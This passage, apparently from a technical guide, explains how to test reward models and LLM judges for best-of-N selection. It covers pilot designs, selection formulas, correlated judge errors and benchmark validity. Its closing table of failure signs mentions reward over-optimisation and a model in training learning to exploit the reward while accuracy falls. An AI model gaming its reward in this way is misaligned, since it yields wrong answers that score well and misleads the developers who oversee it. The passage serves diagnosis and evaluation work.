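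As the number of attempts increased, the chosen answer changed from right to wrong more often, and this happened more with reward models than with voting. The highest-scoring wrong answers were usually rare ones. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models train on a narrow range of responses and misjudge the unusual ones that appear in larger samples. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more varied, also made best-of-N less accurate, although coverage and majority voting stayed stable except at high temperatures.

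The CRISP method takes a score-weighted vote, stops early if few different answers appear, and starts new attempts from the first steps of high-scoring ones. The table gives accuracy on MATH with a process reward model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-N | 61% | 62% |
| Score-weighted vote | 60% | 62% |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% |
| CRISP | 76% | 67% |

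The score-weighted vote alone did no better than best-of-N here, so most of CRISP's gain probably comes from the later rounds, when it builds on good beginnings.

### Running a pilot

A pilot is a small labelled trial of the reward under the conditions in which the system will use it. It can follow these steps:

1. Collect problems like those the system will face and split them into two halves.
2. Have the actual model write 8 to 64 attempts at each problem, with the intended prompt and temperature.
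3. Label the attempts as right or wrong by a better method than the reward, such as hidden tests or expert review.
4. Measure the true and false accept rates and the AUC within each problem.
5. Plot success against N, beside coverage and majority voting.
6. Repeat the measurements on harder problems, other subjects and other answer formats.
7. Choose the selection rule, threshold and N on the first half, then measure the result on the second.

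The plot doesn't require new attempts for every N. If a problem has M scored attempts, the attempt ranked j-th by score is the winner in a random subset of N with probability

(M − j choose N − 1) / (M choose N)

Suppose four attempts, ranked from highest score to lowest, are wrong, right, right and wrong. If we draw some of them at random and keep the highest-scoring one, the probability that it is right is 0.50 when we draw one, 0.50 for two, 0.25 for three and 0 for all four. Averaging these probabilities over all the problems, for each number of attempts, shows whether and where success starts to fall. The formula also reduces the number of attempts that experts need to label. With 64 scored attempts, the highest-scoring of a random 16 is among the top 16 overall 99.5% of the time, so experts could label only those top 16. Estimating accept rates would still require labeling a random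 sample of the rest.

A test needs enough attempts for rare mistakes to show up. In the running example, 50 problems with 16 attempts each yield about 24 attempts with very high scores, about 16 of them wrong. That is enough to notice that the top scores are less reliable than the scores below them. Ten problems would yield only about five such attempts.

Iyengar built a planner, SPLIT, that uses a pilot to choose among models, numbers of attempts, judge calls and thresholds. It applies the success formulas to the measured solve rates and accept rates, then picks the option with the highest predicted success within the budget. On problems outside the pilot, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it in some setting.

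The table shows how many points four ways of using judges lost, on average, compared with the best choice in hindsight.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT, using the pilot's own problems and judge verdicts | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming judges err independently | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Always one judge call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The predictions can be inaccurate in absolute terms and still identify a good option. If a pilot overestimates every option by ten points, the best one still ranks first. In a simulated test on MATH, the largest error in predicted success averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen options lost only 0.54 points.

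Averaging accept rates over problems, which had made the GPQA forecast inaccurate, also leads to worse plans. When Iyengar used average accept rates to choose thresholds for SWE-bench repairs, the plan lost 2.36 points, nearly as many as with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Letting the rates vary between issues reduced the loss to 0.33, because the learned reward accepted repairs more readily on easy issues.

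Extrapolating to higher N is risky when the system submits the top-scoring candidate. On the same repairs, forecasts of its success rate were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple fitted curve. Replacing the measured extreme scores with a normal distribution turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7. A developer who plans to use N = 100 should therefore measure success at N = 100, at least on a few dozen problems.

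Testing rewards on other subjects can change which one to choose. On MATH-500, selecting by Weaver's combined score from 33 scorers reached 86% to 93%, depending on the number of attempts, while selecting by judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, selecting by the same score reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

A pilot tests the whole system, so its results hold only for that system. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting the model, prompt, selection rule, stopping rule and budget together, as well as what the system submits when no answer is valid. Iyengar forecast the coverage of a pool of coding agents from a few of the oldest ones, and every method's forecast was much too low because the newer agents were much stronger.

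### When judges share their mistakes

Extra judge calls helped on GPQA but not on competition mathematics, because a majority vote strengthens whatever verdict most judges already give.

Taking a majority vote over many judge calls can make the accepted answers less reliable than using a single call. In an example from Iyengar, 40% of answers are correct. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive and pass three judge calls in four, while the other 40% pass one call in twenty. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority over very many calls accepts 60%, because it accepts all the persuasive ones and none of the others. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the rest, extra calls don't change how many correct answers it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are correct then falls from 56% with one call to 50% with the majority vote.

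Taking a majority vote over more judge calls can still help when it accepts more wrong answers, if acceptances of correct answers rise more. For example, if each call accepts each correct answer with probability 0.6, a majority vote over many calls accepts them all, and the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 46% to 53%. With real judges, going from one call to nine lowered this share on 61% of MATH-500 problems and raised it on 86% of GPQA problems.

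A pilot can measure how much independent information a panel contains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine models from seven families had a φ of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, which gives 2.2 effective votes. With the same φ, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

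The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

These figures may overstate the problem. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings. But a separate test on choosing the better of two responses gave a similar result, 2.0 effective votes. A different kind of evidence, such as running the code, is likely to add more than a tenth judge.

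### What published benchmarks can predict

Public benchmarks help narrow the list of reward models before a pilot. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Average scores on the benchmark correlate at 0.87 with best-of-N results, though the correlation is weaker on some tasks.

Other benchmarks have been less predictive. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models on three benchmarks of personal preferences and compared those rankings with the models' rankings in best-of-N. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for each of the other two. These values suggest that it ranked only six reward models, too few to distinguish such low correlations from chance.

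Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model's accuracy on labelled pairs poorly predicts its performance in use, and suggest best-of-N results as a better measure. But best-of-N results don't show how well a reward model will work in every role. The two reward models in the SWE-RM study selected repairs almost equally well but differed greatly when used to train a model. A test with four responses also gives little evidence about the extreme scores that decide best-of-100.

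*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the Qwen team's benchmark for step scores, contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step. Each solution stayed in the set only if three of up to five annotators agreed. This rule excluded about 30% of solutions, so the remaining cases are probably clearer than those scored in practice.

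Annotated solutions with a correct final answer more often contained a wrong step when the problems were harder. The share with at least one wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

ProcessBench and best-of-N use step scores differently. On ProcessBench, Gan and colleagues count the first step scoring below 0.5 as the error. For some models, Jia and colleagues instead choose the threshold that works best on one part of the benchmark. For best-of-N, they compare traces by the product or minimum of their step scores. Squaring every score would leave the ranking of traces unchanged, but a valid step with a score of 0.7 would drop to 0.49 and be wrongly marked as an error under the 0.5 threshold.

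ProcessBench scores also don't reliably predict how well a model will guide search. The Qwen team's process model scored higher overall than Gan and colleagues' RSP, but RSP guided beam search better. ProcessBench is most informative for uses that require locating an error, such as giving feedback for a revision. Most of its solutions have fewer than 15 steps, so it doesn't test scorers on long traces.

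### Signs of each failure

The average reward usually can't reveal a fault, because it tends to rise whether the system is finding better answers or just raising its score without improving them. Most of the signs below therefore require labelled answers.

| Sign | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls as N grows, while the winning score keeps rising | Over-optimisation | Fewer attempts or soft selection |
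| Success levels off far below coverage | Too many wrong answers pass | A stricter threshold or better tests |
| With one attempt, the reward lowers success | It rejects correct answers and there is no alternative | No threshold for a single attempt |
| AUC is high overall but near 0.5 within problems | The scores reflect difficulty, not correctness | Using the reward only to decide whether to answer |
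| Majority voting wins on easy problems | Rare wrong answers get high scores | A vote there, and the reward on hard problems |
| More judge calls don't reduce wrong acceptances | Judges share mistakes | A different kind of check |
| Accept rates change with a new model | The new model's answers score higher or lower in general | A new threshold for that model |
| Wider beams do worse | Errors in prefix scores add up during the search | Narrower beams or best-of-N |
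| Reward rises in training while accuracy falls | The model is learning to exploit the reward | Stopping at the best checked version |
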